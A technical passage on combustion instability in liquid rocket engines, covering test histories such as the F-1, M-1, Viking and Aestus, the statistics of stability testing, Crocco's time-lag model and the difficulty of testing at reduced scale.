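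A short calculation supports that verdict. The Titan II test programme had 32 flights. If each flight had a probability p of instability, the probability of seeing none in 32 would be (1 − p)³². This is still 5% when p is 9%, so the clean record could not rule out a failure rate of almost one in eleven at the usual 95% confidence. The evidence was even weaker than this, because at least one missile broke up before its second stage could ignite. The success of all twelve Gemini launchers does not strengthen the argument.

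### Ariane's Viking engine

The Gemini engineers at least knew about their problem before the flights. Europe's Ariane rocket flew successfully on its first launch, in December 1979, and failed on its second, in May 1980. Amicale des Anciens de S.E.P. (2025), an association of former employees of the French company that made the engines, attributes the failure to high-frequency instability in one of the first stage's Viking engines. The association lists six flight failures of Ariane 1 to 4 and attributes only this one to that cause.

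The first flight had used four Vikings, and the second used four more of the same type. A few good burns on one set of engines evidently gave little assurance about the next set. Engineers responded with analysis and more firing. At the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Schmitt and Lourme (1981), in *A model of instability of liquid propellant engine with radial injection*, tried to calculate how oscillations develop in a Viking, whose propellants enter from the side instead of through a flat plate at the end. Their model came after the failure, and it treated the waves as small departures from a steady flow. Such a model can describe how small oscillations grow or decay, but not how large a disturbance the engine can survive.

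Germany's test site at Lampoldshausen fired Viking injectors individually before they were accepted for use. DLR's *Setting up a Viking engine on the test stand* counts 35 such acceptance tests for the Ariane 3 alone between 1980 and 1984. An acceptance test checks each part itself, so it can catch a defect that a test of the design would miss.

### The M-1, an attempt to avoid trial and error

According to *M-1 Injector Development* (Dankhoff, Johnsen and colleagues, 1968), some engine programmes had tried as many as 100 full-size injectors before finding a satisfactory one. NASA and Aerojet wanted to avoid this "cut and try" approach with the M-1, a hydrogen-oxygen engine with about the thrust of the F-1. In late 1964 they committed to a single injector design and planned generous margins wherever knowledge was lacking.

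The M-1's designers started from the J-2, a smaller hydrogen-oxygen engine that had suffered acoustic instability early in its development. In each element of its injector, liquid oxygen flowed through a tube and hydrogen through a ring-shaped gap around it. Earlier tests had shown that this arrangement was more stable when the hydrogen moved much faster than the oxygen, because fast hydrogen breaks up the oxygen jet and mixes with it better. One NASA test injector became unstable whenever the ratio of hydrogen speed to oxygen speed fell below about 6.5, while the J-2's element became unstable at about 2.6. The designers therefore knew that a higher ratio improved stability, but not how high it had to be in a new engine. They chose a ratio of about 18 for the M-1, 40% above the J-2's normal value.

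They also set the end of each oxygen tube 6.1 millimetres behind the injector face. Recessing the tubes had helped the J-2, but nobody could calculate the best depth.

The engineers next had to choose between 1,184 large elements and 3,248 small ones. Large elements tend to be more stable but less efficient. Calculations of propellant mixing suggested that the large elements would probably miss the efficiency target, so the engineers chose the small ones and relied on the speed ratio, the recessed tubes and a set of baffles for stability.

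The engineers used a theory developed at Princeton to lay out the baffles. According to the theory, the third and fourth tangential modes, at 2,000 to 3,000 hertz, were the most likely to cause trouble, so the engineers divided the injector face into 19 compartments to suppress them. The theory gave no guidance on the baffles' length. The engineers chose 10 centimetres based on experience and later cut it to 8.9 because the tips were hard to cool.

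While Aerojet built the full-size injector, NASA fired the same elements 66 times in a chamber 13.7 centimetres across, about an eighth of the M-1's width. The engineers found no instability at or near the intended operating conditions. In some firings they used a longer chamber, whose lengthwise resonance was meant to imitate the sideways resonance of the full-size one. Two weak oscillations appeared, both far from normal conditions. Dankhoff and colleagues concluded that these gave no quantitative information about the M-1, because nobody knew how to relate lengthwise oscillations in a small chamber to sideways ones in a large chamber.

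The full-size injector then ran stably under all normal conditions at full thrust. To find its limit, the engineers cooled the hydrogen below its normal 78 kelvin, which made it denser and therefore slower. The engine began to screech at 42 to 45 kelvin and, when they warmed the hydrogen again, kept screeching until about 55 kelvin. Between those temperatures, whether the engine screeched depended on whether it was already screeching, as expected of an engine susceptible to triggered instability. The hydrogen's normal temperature was well above this range.

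The engineers also removed the baffles and repeated the test. Screech began at the same temperature, but the pressure swings grew from less than a tenth of the chamber pressure to nearly all of it. So the M-1's baffles weakened the instability without making it any less likely to start. In the smaller hydrogen engine that Hannum and colleagues tested, baffles had also delayed the start.

The M-1 is the best evidence from this period that engineers could make a very large injector stable without trying dozens of designs. It is weaker evidence that they could have done so without firing it, because they had not calculated that it would be stable and wrote that they could not guarantee it. They had chosen a design with a wide stability margin, but only the full-size firings could show how wide. Those firings were few and short, because NASA was already closing the programme and the engineers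 needed a test chamber to survive only about four runs of three to five seconds.

The propellant helped too. In *Apollo Design Steps*, a set of newsgroup posts, spaceflight writer Spencer (1997) calls engines that inject one propellant as a fast gas "virtually immune" to high-frequency instability. His example is the Space Shuttle's main engine, whose designers included baffles and resonators from the start and turned out not to need them. The J-2's early troubles show that "virtually immune" is too strong, at least for hydrogen that is cold and slow. Success with hydrogen is less relevant to engines such as the F-1 and the Viking, which injected both propellants as liquids.

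### Small chambers and pintles

Designers can also choose an engine shape that is less prone to instability. The frequency of each acoustic mode is inversely proportional to the width of the chamber. In Spencer's simplified explanation, details of the injector determine the range of frequencies to which the flame responds. Even the lowest sideways mode of a narrow chamber may lie above that range, while several modes of a wide chamber may fall inside it, which is why the M-1's designers worried about the third and fourth tangential modes more than the first.

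Soviet designers often divided a large engine into several chambers fed by one set of pumps. The RD-107, used on rockets of the Soyuz family since the 1950s, has four chambers, as does the later RD-170, which produces more thrust than the F-1. At the same pressure and flow per unit of area, each of four chambers is half as wide as a single large one, and its acoustic frequencies are twice as high. However, the engine needs more plumbing, has more wall to cool, and depends on four injectors working instead of one.

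Small chambers make instability less likely but do not rule it out. The lunar module's ascent engine had a single very small chamber and still failed its bomb tests. Spencer adds that NASA managed to provoke high-frequency instability even in the Shuttle's small attitude-control thrusters, to general surprise. He also reports that the makers of the four-chamber Soyuz upper-stage engine glue felt ribs inside the chambers to prevent a rare, "poorly-understood" instability at start-up. The ribs add damping for the first moments and then burn away.

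A pintle injector replaces the usual hundreds or thousands of small elements with one large element in the centre. One propellant flows along a central post as a hollow sheet, and the other sprays outwards from the post and collides with the sheet. The American company TRW used a pintle in the lunar module's descent engine, which had to throttle. A sliding sleeve narrowed the openings as the flow fell, which maintained the pressure drop across the injector.

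TRW reported that none of its pintle engines had ever suffered combustion instability. Supporters suggest that a pintle burns the propellants away from the places where the pressure of a sideways wave is strongest. The record is impressive, but it is self-reported, and many of the engines were small. The largest, tested in 2000, had somewhat less than half the F-1's thrust and burned hydrogen, which would have made it more stable with other injectors too. No one bomb-tested a pintle and a conventional injector in the same large kerosene chamber. The closest comparison is between the two lunar module engines, which burned the same propellants but differed in size and in many other ways.

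### What a stability test has to specify

All of these designs still have to be tested, and a test means little unless engineers specify in advance how hard they will disturb the engine and how quickly it must recover. At first, engineers waited for instabilities to happen on their own. Aerojet-General's engineers recalled in *Gemini Stability Improvement Program* (1965) that waiting had held the subject back for years, because a random instability rarely occurred when the right instruments were in place. They had also observed that some disturbance of the combustion preceded nearly every instability, so they decided to create the disturbance themselves.

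In 1958 Aerojet built a pulse gun, a short barrel that fired a shock wave sideways into the chamber. Its engineers rated each design by the largest pressure jump it could survive. But a sideways shock might excite some acoustic modes more than others, while natural disturbances have no preferred direction, so the Gemini contract required a non-directional bomb. It was to be placed about 2.5 centimetres beyond the tips of the baffles, halfway between the chamber's axis and its wall.

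The contract set the charge at 220 grains, or 14 grams, for tests in a heavy uncooled chamber. For the real chamber, with walls made of thin cooling tubes, it required only a charge too small to do damage. Aerojet's engineers found that 220 grains could bend the baffles and that even 40 grains could dent the tubes. The standard F-1 bomb held 13.5 grains, a sixteenth of the Gemini charge, though the F-1 had many times the thrust. The explosives and their casings differed, so the weights do not give the relative strength of the shocks. The size of the pressure jump in the chamber is a better comparison, and "passed a bomb test" is hard to interpret without it.

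American industry gathered its practice into guidelines, published in 1997 as CPIA Publication 655, for specifying stability and verifying it. For the permitted damp time, US specifications have commonly used

t = 1,250 / √f milliseconds,

where f is the frequency of the oscillation in hertz. At 500 hertz the limit is 56 milliseconds, so the 45 milliseconds demanded of the flight-qualified F-1 was somewhat stricter. At 3,000 hertz it is 23 milliseconds. The limit gets shorter as the frequency rises, but the number of cycles it allows goes up, from 28 to 68.

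Damp time also gives a rough measure of an engine's stability margin. If a 500-hertz oscillation decays at a steady rate to a tenth of its original size in 45 milliseconds, it loses about 10% of its size in each cycle. That 10% is the difference between what the losses remove and what the flame adds, and a fairly small change in the flame's response could eliminate it.

Engineers also have to repeat the test across the engine's operating range, since the stability margin may be smaller at the edges. According to *Space shuttle maneuvering engine reusable thrust chamber program*, engineers testing the Shuttle's orbital manoeuvring engine set off bombs over the full range of chamber pressures and mixture ratios, with the fuel heated to the temperature it would have after cooling the chamber wall. They found that stability around 2,600 to 2,800 hertz depended on the flow through the injector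 as well as on the acoustics of the chamber. A bomb test of the bare injector at a single setting could have missed this.

### How much smooth running proves

The F-1 programme included 38,798 seconds of firing without a spontaneous instability. That is nearly 11 hours, and it sounds conclusive. Suppose that instabilities occur at random at a constant average rate λ. The probability of seeing none in a time T is then e^(−λT). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

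λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the F-1, it gives an upper bound of 3/38,798 per second, or about one instability every 13,000 seconds. The first stage of a Saturn V burned five F-1s for about 150 seconds each, a total of about 750 engine-seconds. At the upper bound, the chance of an instability during one flight would be 1 − e^(−0.058), or nearly 6%.

The true rate may have been far lower, or zero. The 6% is only an upper bound from the smooth firings alone. To lower that bound to one flight in a thousand, engineers would have needed about 2.25 million seconds of firing without an instability, or 26 days of continuous running, equivalent to 15,000 full-length burns.

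Large disturbances are rare, so an engineer who waits for one may have to keep firing the engine for a long time. In a bomb test, the engineer can set off an explosion during the first run to create a disturbance larger than any expected in flight, and see whether the engine recovers. If it does, it should also survive the smaller disturbances that occur on their own.

The case for bomb testing depends on that last step, which is an assumption about physics. Counted only as passes and failures, bomb tests are no more informative than any other small sample. If an engine recovers from all 14 bombs in a series, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is still almost one in five. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 recoveries in a row. Damp times add information, but on the F-1 they varied too widely for a few fast recoveries to rule out an occasional slow one.

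The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is a poor assumption for many engines. The Titan II's second stage, for example, was most at risk in its first moments of firing. For an engine like that, the number of starts matters more than the total firing time, because a thousand seconds of steady running adds almost nothing to what one start has shown. Spencer also notes that an engine may be stable at every fixed throttle setting but become unstable while changing between them.

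Aerojet's engineers tried to cover more of these cases in the Gemini programme. They built devices that sent shocks through the propellant lines, to see whether the feed system and the flame could drive each other. They also built a simple pressurized rig with fast control valves that imitated the start-up of a complete engine. Both methods could reproduce only conditions the engineers had thought of, but with the valves these included conditions too rare or extreme to obtain on demand from the real engine. The engineers could also collect several results in one firing of the rig, at about a tenth of the usual cost.

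### Conditions met in flight

On 12 July 2001, the upper stage of an Ariane 5 left two satellites in orbits that were too low. Its Aestus engine had produced about 20% too little thrust and shut down some 80 seconds early (Bulloch, 2001, *Ariane 5 Failure Will Cause 2 Months Delay*). The inquiry board found that combustion had become unstable at ignition (ESA, *Plan drawn up to meet recommendations of enquiry into Flight 142*). The engine then burned inefficiently and used up one propellant too soon.

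The board traced the instability to an interaction between the stage's feed system and the flow passages of the combustion chamber. Setting off a bomb in the chamber of an isolated engine might not reveal this, because the interaction also depends on the feed system. The full statement, reproduced in SpaceDaily's *Arianespace Identifies Cause Of Ariane 5 Failure* (2001), includes recommendations to make ignition smoother, model the flow during ignition, demonstrate the margins by firing and change the test benches to match flight conditions more closely. The last recommendation implies that earlier ground tests had not matched flight conditions closely enough.

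By the end of August, engineers had fired the engine in three series of tests and achieved a "soft" ignition. They had also built a model of the ignition from the earlier firings, and its results came close to what they measured in the third series, SpaceNews reported. This was a success for modelling, though the model relied on data from the same engine. Engineers still depended on firings for much of their proof. When the makers later produced new Aestus engines to launch Europe's Galileo navigation satellites, the test campaign included 115 ignitions, according to DLR.

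Reusable rockets have to restart their engines while falling tail first through the air, with the remaining propellant moving about in nearly empty tanks, and these conditions are hard to reproduce on a test stand. On 3 December 2025, the Chinese company LandSpace tried to land the first stage of its Zhuque-3 rocket on the rocket's maiden flight. The engines reignited about 3.3 kilometres above the ground to slow the fall. Dai Zheng, the rocket's chief commander, said "abnormal combustion" followed. The stage crashed near the edge of the landing pad, according to Global Times' *Zhuque-3 chief commander reveals cause of Y1 rocket's failed recovery* (2026).

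"Abnormal combustion" could mean an acoustic instability, an uneven supply of propellant, a violent ignition or a fire outside the chamber, and Dai's account does not specify which. The flight provided measurements of the conditions during the return, which LandSpace used to change the next rocket. That rocket had a simpler propulsion system and lit fewer engines for the landing. It flew on 19 August 2026, and Global Times described its recovery test as a success.

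## What theory can calculate and what it must be told

An engineer can estimate a combustion chamber's resonant frequencies from its dimensions and the speed of sound in its gas. To predict whether a resonance will grow, the engineer also has to know how the flame responds to it, and that information has mostly come from firings of similar engines. Theory has therefore been more useful for explaining instabilities after they occur than for predicting them.

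### The frequency of the first tangential mode

Small pressure waves in a gas at rest obey the wave equation,

∂²p′/∂t² = c² ∇²p′

where p′ is the departure of the pressure from its mean, c is the speed of sound, and ∇²p′ measures how far the pressure around a point exceeds the pressure at the point itself. For the first tangential mode, the side-to-side sloshing of the gas, the solution is

p′ = A J₁(2πfr/c) cos θ cos 2πft

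Here A is the size of the wave, f its frequency, r the distance from the chamber's axis and θ the angle around it. J₁ is a Bessel function, a standard mathematical curve that starts at zero on the axis, rises to a peak and then falls.

If the pressure were still rising or falling with r at the wall, the difference would push gas through the metal. The peak of J₁ must therefore lie exactly at the wall. J₁ peaks where 2πfr/c equals 1.841, and at the wall r is half the chamber's diameter D, so

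f = 1.841 c/(πD)

The F-1's injector face was 1.0 metre across. The speed of sound in its burned gas was near 1,200 metres per second, judging by Oefelein and Yang's figures for the nozzle flow. With these values, the formula gives about 700 hertz. The engine oscillated at about 540 hertz without baffles and at 440 to 460 hertz with them.

The formula gives 540 hertz only if the speed of sound is about 920 metres per second. Sirignano notes that a chamber's frequencies depend on the speed of sound and the gas velocity throughout the chamber, and on the shape of the nozzle's entrance. The sound speed and the gas velocity probably both lowered the F-1's frequency, though this is inferred from general theory and the engine's dimensions, not from measurements inside it.

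The speed of sound varies as the square root of the ratio of the gas's temperature to its molecular mass. Near the injector, the F-1's chamber was full of cold spray and unburned vapour. If that ratio averaged about 60% of its fully burned value over the region where the wave was strongest, the whole gap would disappear.

The gas was also moving fast. The F-1's throat, the narrowest part of its nozzle, had nearly four fifths of the chamber's area, so the gas must have reached about 0.55 times the speed of sound by the end of the chamber. Gas flowing through a duct at M times the speed of sound lowers the frequency of a tangential mode to √(1 − M²) times its value in still gas. That would reduce 700 hertz to about 590 if all the gas moved at the final speed. The real effect must have been smaller, because the gas near the injector moved slowly.

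Baffles lower the frequency further. Yang, Yoon and Wicker (1993), in *Acoustic Waves in Baffled Liquid-Propellant Rocket Engines*, calculated the sound field in a flat, rectangular chamber with a single blade on the injector face. The frequency of the lowest sideways mode fell steadily as they lengthened the blade, and was down by more than a quarter when the blade's length reached 0.4 times the chamber's width. They suggest the frequency falls because the gas has to follow a longer path around the blade.

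The F-1's baffle blades were shorter than a twelfth of the chamber's width, yet they lowered the frequency by about 15%. This may be because the baffles formed 13 compartments instead of two.

An error of this size matters to a designer because an acoustic cavity tuned to 700 hertz would do little against a wave at 540 hertz. But engineers can easily correct the frequency by measuring it in a single unstable firing. For the hydrogen engine that Hannum and colleagues tested, the calculated frequency was already within 10% of the measured one.

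### The balance of growth and damping

A small oscillation grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so its amplitude varies as e^(αt). The growth rate α is the rate at which the flame strengthens the wave minus the rate at which losses weaken it. An oscillation that shrinks to a tenth of its size in 45 milliseconds, the recovery time required of the flight-qualified F-1, has a growth rate of about −50 per second.

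To calculate the flame's contribution, theorists add a source to the wave equation. Martinez-Sanchez, in *Lecture 23*, shows that heating the gas, adding more gas and splitting its molecules into lighter ones all drive sound in the same way, because each makes the gas expand. If m is the mass of hot gas that burning produces per unit of volume and time, and m′ is its departure from the mean m̄, then

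∂²p′/∂t² − c²∇²p′ = c² ∂m′/∂t

The left side contains only acoustics. The difficulty is in m′, the combustion response.

### Crocco's time-lag model

In the 1950s, Luigi Crocco described the combustion response with two numbers. He assumed that only the last part of the delay between injection and burning responds to pressure, and he called the length of this part the sensitive time lag, τ. The interaction index, n, is the percentage by which the processes that prepare the propellant for burning speed up when the pressure is 1% higher.

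A parcel of propellant burns when these processes have advanced by a fixed amount. In symbols, the integral of pⁿ over the last τ seconds is constant. At each moment, the newest instant enters this integral and the oldest one drops out. If the pressure is higher now than it was one lag ago, a shorter interval is enough, so τ shrinks and the burning rate rises above the injection rate. For small oscillations, this gives

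m′/m̄ = n [p′(t) − p′(t − τ)]/p̄

If τ equals one wave period, the two pressures in the brackets are the same and the flame adds nothing to the wave. If τ is half a period, they are opposite in sign and the burning rate peaks when the pressure does, which is the most dangerous case under Rayleigh's criterion.

Putting this response into the wave equation, and adding losses that would by themselves make the wave decay at a rate δ, gives a growth rate of approximately

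α = (nK/2)(1 − cos 2πfτ) − δ

This holds for a tangential mode that does not vary along the chamber, when the burning is spread evenly across it. K is the ratio of specific heats, γ, divided by the average time the gas spends in the chamber. If the gas stays for an average of 2 milliseconds and γ is 1.2, K is 600 per second.

Suppose this chamber resonates at 500 hertz and its losses are 200 per second. Let n be 0.5, the value Martinez-Sanchez reports for coaxial injectors, in which one propellant flows around the other.

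| Time lag τ | Gain from the flame (per second) | Losses (per second) | Growth rate (per second) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 ms | 150 | 200 | −50 | shrinks to a tenth in 46 ms |
| 0.6 ms | 196 | 200 | −4 | shrinks to a tenth in about 600 ms |
| 0.7 ms | 238 | 200 | +38 | grows tenfold in 60 ms |
| 1.0 ms | 300 | 200 | +100 | grows tenfold in 23 ms |

An engine that almost meets the F-1's requirement becomes unstable by itself if the lag grows by 0.2 milliseconds, a tenth of one cycle.

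Engineers draw such results as a map, with τ along one axis and n along the other. Each acoustic mode has an unstable zone, which reaches its lowest n where τ is half the mode's period. In this example, that point is at n = 0.33 and τ = 1 millisecond. Higher-frequency modes have zones at smaller τ, so a change that moves an engine out of one zone can move it into another, and the designer has to find a point outside all of them.

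The theory separates the acoustics of the chamber from the response of the flame, which Martinez-Sanchez counts as a strength. Engineers can measure n and τ for a type of injector in one chamber and use them in calculations for another chamber.

### Where the two numbers come from

Martinez-Sanchez calls n and τ "basically empirical" and notes that researchers have laboriously gathered a large collection of values from tests. According to Sirignano, Crocco himself regarded the theory as a stopgap until researchers understood unsteady combustion better.

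It is hard to infer the two unknown numbers from a firing. At the edge of instability, the flame's gain equals the losses, which gives one equation. The frequency can supply a second, because the flame shifts it slightly. But the shift is at most 24 hertz in the example above, so an engineer would have to know the frequency without the flame's influence to within a few hertz. The simple formula was off by 160 hertz for the F-1.

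The values of n and τ may also change when the engine changes. Sirignano notes that the theory is strictly violated if fitting the data requires a different n or τ at each frequency. In that case, the two values only describe how strongly and how late the flame responded at the test frequency.

Yang and colleagues describe experiments in which Reardon found that pressure alone could not explain sideways oscillations and that the gas's sideways velocity also strongly affected burning. Reardon's group calculated that this effect would strongly destabilize a wave spinning around the chamber but have no influence on one sloshing from side to side. Including velocity adds more indices to the model, and each needs its own data. With enough indices, an engineer can fit the model to almost any past firing and still be unable to predict new ones.

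One model of the effect of baffles, which Yang and colleagues attribute to Oberg and co-workers, treated the gas as frictionless and placed all the burning at the injector face. Baffles concentrate the pressure oscillation at the face, so the model implied that longer baffles make an engine less stable, but tests had shown the opposite. Oberg's group then let the combustion response vary across the face in a way that matched the tests.

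Yang and colleagues found the same concentration of pressure in their calculations, and also found that sideways gas motion nearly vanishes between the blades, which should help if the flame responds mainly to velocity. An acoustic calculation gives the size of both effects, but the engineer still has to know whether the flame is more sensitive to pressure or to velocity. The models in *Combustion stability with baffles, absorbers and velocity sensitive combustion* likewise give stability limits in terms of combustion-response parameters.

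Theory did much better when there was no spray. Sirignano describes a small experimental rocket that burned gases mixed before they entered the chamber. Its flame responded in about a tenth of a millisecond, much faster than the oscillation, so Sirignano and Crocco could calculate the response from a simple model of the chemistry. The rocket was stable near the ideal mixture, where the flame was hot, and unstable when the mixture was much richer or leaner in fuel. The theory explained why the two stability limits occurred at the same flame temperature, and it agreed very well with the experiment.

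In a liquid-propellant engine, a designer could try to calculate τ from the evaporation of the drops. A drop's evaporation time is roughly proportional to the square of its diameter. If the sensitive lag changes in the same proportion, drops 10% wider than expected would lengthen the lag in the example from 0.5 to about 0.6 milliseconds and use up nearly the whole stability margin. Sirignano lists initial drop sizes among the inputs an evaporation model needs, so the calculated lag would still depend on an uncertain estimate of how the liquid jets break up into drops.

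Larger drops can also reduce the flame's gain, because they lengthen τ and the gain falls as τ increases beyond half a period. Larger drops helped the F-1, but its designers could not have predicted this from the simple model without already knowing τ. A newer approach is to simulate the flame in detail and put its response into a simpler acoustic model, as *Low-Order Modeling and High-Fidelity Simulations for the Prediction of Combustion Instabilities* (Laurent, 2020) aims to do.

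### Limit cycles and thresholds

With a constant growth rate, an oscillation would grow for ever. In reality the growth rate depends on amplitude. Suppose that the stable engine in the first row of the table has a growth rate of

−50 + 1,330A² − 1,950A⁴ per second

where A is the amplitude as a fraction of the chamber pressure. The numbers are invented, but the form is a common one. The second term could represent strong waves that tear drops apart and make them burn faster, and the third could represent losses that increase at high amplitude.

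The growth rate is zero at amplitudes of about 0.2 and 0.8. An oscillation smaller than 0.2 dies out, but a larger one grows until it settles into a limit cycle at 0.8. The engine is therefore prone to triggered instability.

Stopping the oscillation is harder than preventing it. In this example, the first term would have to fall from −50 to about −230 before the limit cycle disappeared. The M-1 showed this kind of behaviour. To stop its screech, engineers had to warm the hydrogen well past the temperature at which the screech had begun.

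Linear theory gives only the first term, so two engines with the same calculated growth rate can have very different thresholds. In 1969, Crocco wrote that "rockets can now be made linearly stable without too much difficulty" and asked whether disturbances above a certain size might still grow. Juniper and Sujith call his optimism misplaced in *Sensitivity and Nonlinearity of Thermoacoustic Oscillations* (2018), a review of heat-driven oscillations in rockets, gas turbines and laboratory burners.

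Theorists have had some success explaining the size of limit cycles. In the premixed gas rocket, the wave steepened into a shock that ran back and forth along the chamber. Shocks turn a wave's energy into heat, and Sirignano and Crocco used this loss to calculate the amplitude at which the wave would stop growing. At a fixed mixture, that amplitude was proportional to the ratio of the gas's average speed to the speed of sound.

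For other flames, researchers measure the response directly by forcing the flame at many frequencies and amplitudes. They then put the results into an acoustic model and look for combinations of frequency and amplitude at which the growth rate is zero. This has worked well for groups of small gas flames, but the method assumes that the oscillation is a pure sine wave, which is not always true. Juniper and Sujith show simulations of a simple flame in a duct. The oscillation could repeat every cycle, repeat every second cycle or become chaotic, and it switched abruptly between these behaviours as the flame's position changed.

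Whether a disturbance triggers an instability depends on its shape as well as its size. A disturbance made up of several modes can grow for a short time even when each mode on its own would decay. *Non-normality and nonlinearity in thermoacoustic instabilities* (Sujith, Juniper and Schmid, 2016) reviews how this brief growth can help trigger a sustained oscillation. Juniper has calculated the weakest disturbance that would trigger an oscillation in a tube containing a hot wire. No one has done this calculation for the thousands of sprays in a large rocket engine, so engineers cannot be sure that a bomb produces the most dangerous disturbance of a given strength.

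### Random triggers

*Uncertainty Quantification of Non-linear Oscillation Triggering* models the disturbances that can trigger instability as random. They include changes in the flow through the injectors, local pressure pulses and a sudden acceleration of the whole chamber. In the model, a given disturbance always has the same outcome, either a wave that decays or one that grows to a limit cycle.

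A researcher could turn this into a probability by running the model for thousands of random disturbances and counting how many lead to a limit cycle. Related studies need far fewer runs because they use polynomial chaos, which fits the outcome as a polynomial in the random quantities. One of these studies considered an oxygen-methane engine with one or more injectors temporarily blocked, and also considered using well-timed blockages to stop an oscillation that had already begun.

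A designer could use such calculations to compare disturbances and decide which to test. To calculate a real engine's failure rate, the designer would also need to know how often injectors become blocked and how large the pressure pulses are. These events are rare, and a test programme may not include enough of them for a reliable estimate.

### Why small errors change the answer

Yang and colleagues write that less than 0.1% of the heat a flame releases is typically enough to start and maintain a severe oscillation. A model can therefore be accurate about nearly all of the heat release and still be wrong about stability.

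The growth rate is also the difference between two larger numbers. In the first row of the table, the flame adds 150 per second and the losses remove 200. If the true gain were 20% higher and the true losses 10% lower, both would be 180 and the oscillation would not decay. Errors of this size would be acceptable in many engineering calculations.

Juniper and Sujith attribute most of the difficulty to the time lag, τ. When τ is not small compared with the period of the wave, modest changes in it strongly affect growth, and τ is itself sensitive to modest changes in design. In the worked example, changing τ by a factor of 1.4 is enough to turn damping into growth. They cite an experiment in which changing the angle of the cup around a swirling injector changed τ by a factor of 1.5. In another, τ changed by a factor of 2.8 when the flame attached differently at the same operating condition.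 In a third, a 3% change in fuel flow changed the strength of the flame's response by more than 30%.

The experiments with swirling injectors and attached flames used laboratory burners, not rockets. Juniper and Sujith expect liquid fuels to be even more sensitive, because the lag then also depends on how jets break up and drops evaporate. These processes change at different rates as an engine gets larger or its pressure rises. Juniper and Sujith give this as one reason instability tends to reappear late in development, after tests of separate components have seemed satisfactory.

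The growth rate is also sensitive to small design changes near points where two modes have the same frequency and growth rate and merge into one. Near such a point, the growth rate changes with the square root of the design change, so a change of one part in 10,000 can have an effect of about one part in 100. Juniper and Sujith calculated where these points lie for a simple tube, and three of the six laboratory systems they list reach the range where the points occur. *Degenerate perturbation theory in thermoacoustics* (2020) develops ways to calculate sensitivities when modes coincide, which often happens in ring-shaped gas-turbine combustors because of their symmetry.

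All of this makes prediction hard near the boundary between stable and unstable designs, but it matters less farther away. In the worked example, the flame can never add more than 300 per second, whatever the time lag τ. If baffles and cavities raised the losses to 400 per second, the engine would be stable against small disturbances, and the designer would not need to know τ. The M-1's engineers followed a similar strategy when they chose a design with generous margins. The designer still needs an upper limit on n and a reliable figure for the losses. Changes that improve stability can also reduce performance, as they often did on the F-1.

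### Using the sensitivity to fix an engine

A small change in design can make an unstable engine stable, for the same reason that a small error can make a stable engine look unstable. Juniper and Sujith point out that engineers have usually eliminated oscillations with minor alterations found by trial and error. The F-1's engineers, for example, greatly improved its stability by tilting some of its oxidizer jets about eight degrees.

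Adjoint methods help a designer find the right alteration among thousands. They solve a companion set of equations once for each unstable mode, and the solution shows how the growth rate would respond to a small change in any of the model's parameters. The designer then doesn't have to change each parameter separately and recalculate the growth rate every time.

*Sensitivity analysis of a time-delayed thermo-acoustic system via an adjoint-based approach* (Magri and Juniper, 2013) applied the method to a tube with a hot wire inside. A small increase in the time delay affected the growth rate more than the frequency, while a small increase in the wire's temperature affected the frequency more. Similar calculations showed that a wire mesh, which resists the motion of the gas, would damp the sound most effectively at the ends of the tube. Juniper and Sujith report that experiments confirmed this.

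A hot wire in a tube is far simpler than a rocket engine, and an adjoint calculation is only as accurate as its model. In the worked example, shortening the lag τ from 0.5 to 0.4 milliseconds almost doubles the rate of decay. If the true lag were 1.3 milliseconds, shortening it by the same 0.1 milliseconds would raise the growth rate from 38 to 71 per second. A designer who had the wrong value for τ could therefore make the engine less stable.

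The case for adjoint methods is strongest once an engine is already firing. Engineers then know which mode is unstable and roughly how fast it grows, so they only need to know which changes would reduce that growth, and they can check each change in the next firing. Before the first firing, they have to predict the growth rate itself accurately for every mode across the whole operating range. Adjoint methods may therefore save many later firings, but engineers still need the first ones.

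Juniper and Sujith accept that the method needs a reliable model, and that extreme sensitivity makes one hard to build. They write that experimenters need a faithful copy of the engine running at realistic conditions to measure the flame's response accurately. They propose starting with automated experiments on heavily instrumented laboratory rigs, then correcting the model's parameters on rigs that increasingly resemble the engine.

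## Experiments on small combustors and the problem of scale

BKD, a research combustor at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is 8 centimetres across, and its first tangential mode oscillates at about 10,000 hertz. The F-1's injector face was 1 metre across, and the same mode oscillated at about 500 hertz. A process that takes one millisecond lasts half a cycle in the F-1 and ten cycles in BKD.

In Crocco's time-lag model, this difference can determine whether a flame drives an oscillation. A flame with a sensitive lag of one millisecond would drive the F-1's oscillation as strongly as possible but add no energy to BKD's. If the lag grew by 0.05 milliseconds, the driving would barely change in the F-1 but would rise from zero to its maximum in BKD.

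The chamber's width largely determines its acoustic frequencies, but the time that propellants take to mix and burn depends on the size and speed of the jets and on the pressure. Putting the same injector elements into a smaller chamber therefore raises the frequency but leaves the burning time roughly unchanged. Juniper and Sujith's proposal to begin with laboratory rigs depends on how far experimenters can overcome this mismatch.

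### Why everything cannot shrink together

Hulka's *Scaling of Performance in Liquid Propellant Rocket Engine Combustion Devices* lists nine dimensionless numbers that must match for even steady burning to be the same in two chambers of different sizes. Theorists in the 1950s reduced the list to the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's inertia with its viscosity and governs turbulence, and the Damköhler number, which compares the time the gas takes to cross a region with the time it takes to burn.

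A model of the F-1 the size of BKD would be 12.5 times smaller. At the F-1's pressure, it would have the same Reynolds number only if the flow were 12.5 times faster. The propellants would then cross the chamber in 1/156 of the time, so they would also have to burn 156 times faster, and Hulka remarks that it is not obvious how to achieve this. The gas at the end of the F-1's chamber already moved at about half the speed of sound, so the gas in the model could not move 12.5 times faster.

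Crocco proposed raising the pressure instead. If burning time is inversely proportional to pressure, the speeds can stay the same as the chamber shrinks, but the pressure has to rise. The F-1 ran at 77 atmospheres, so its model would need about 960. American developers in the 1950s and 1960s had little reason to struggle with such rules, because they had the money to test at full size.

Another rule comes from test records. An engineer named Hewitt compared chamber widths with d/V, the injector hole diameter divided by the jet speed, which is the time a jet takes to travel its own width. The records suggest that a smaller chamber keeps about the same stability margin if d/V shrinks in proportion to the chamber's width, and therefore to the period of its acoustic modes. By this rule, the F-1's 7.14-millimetre fuel holes would shrink to 0.57 millimetres in a chamber the size of BKD's, if the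 jet speed stayed the same.

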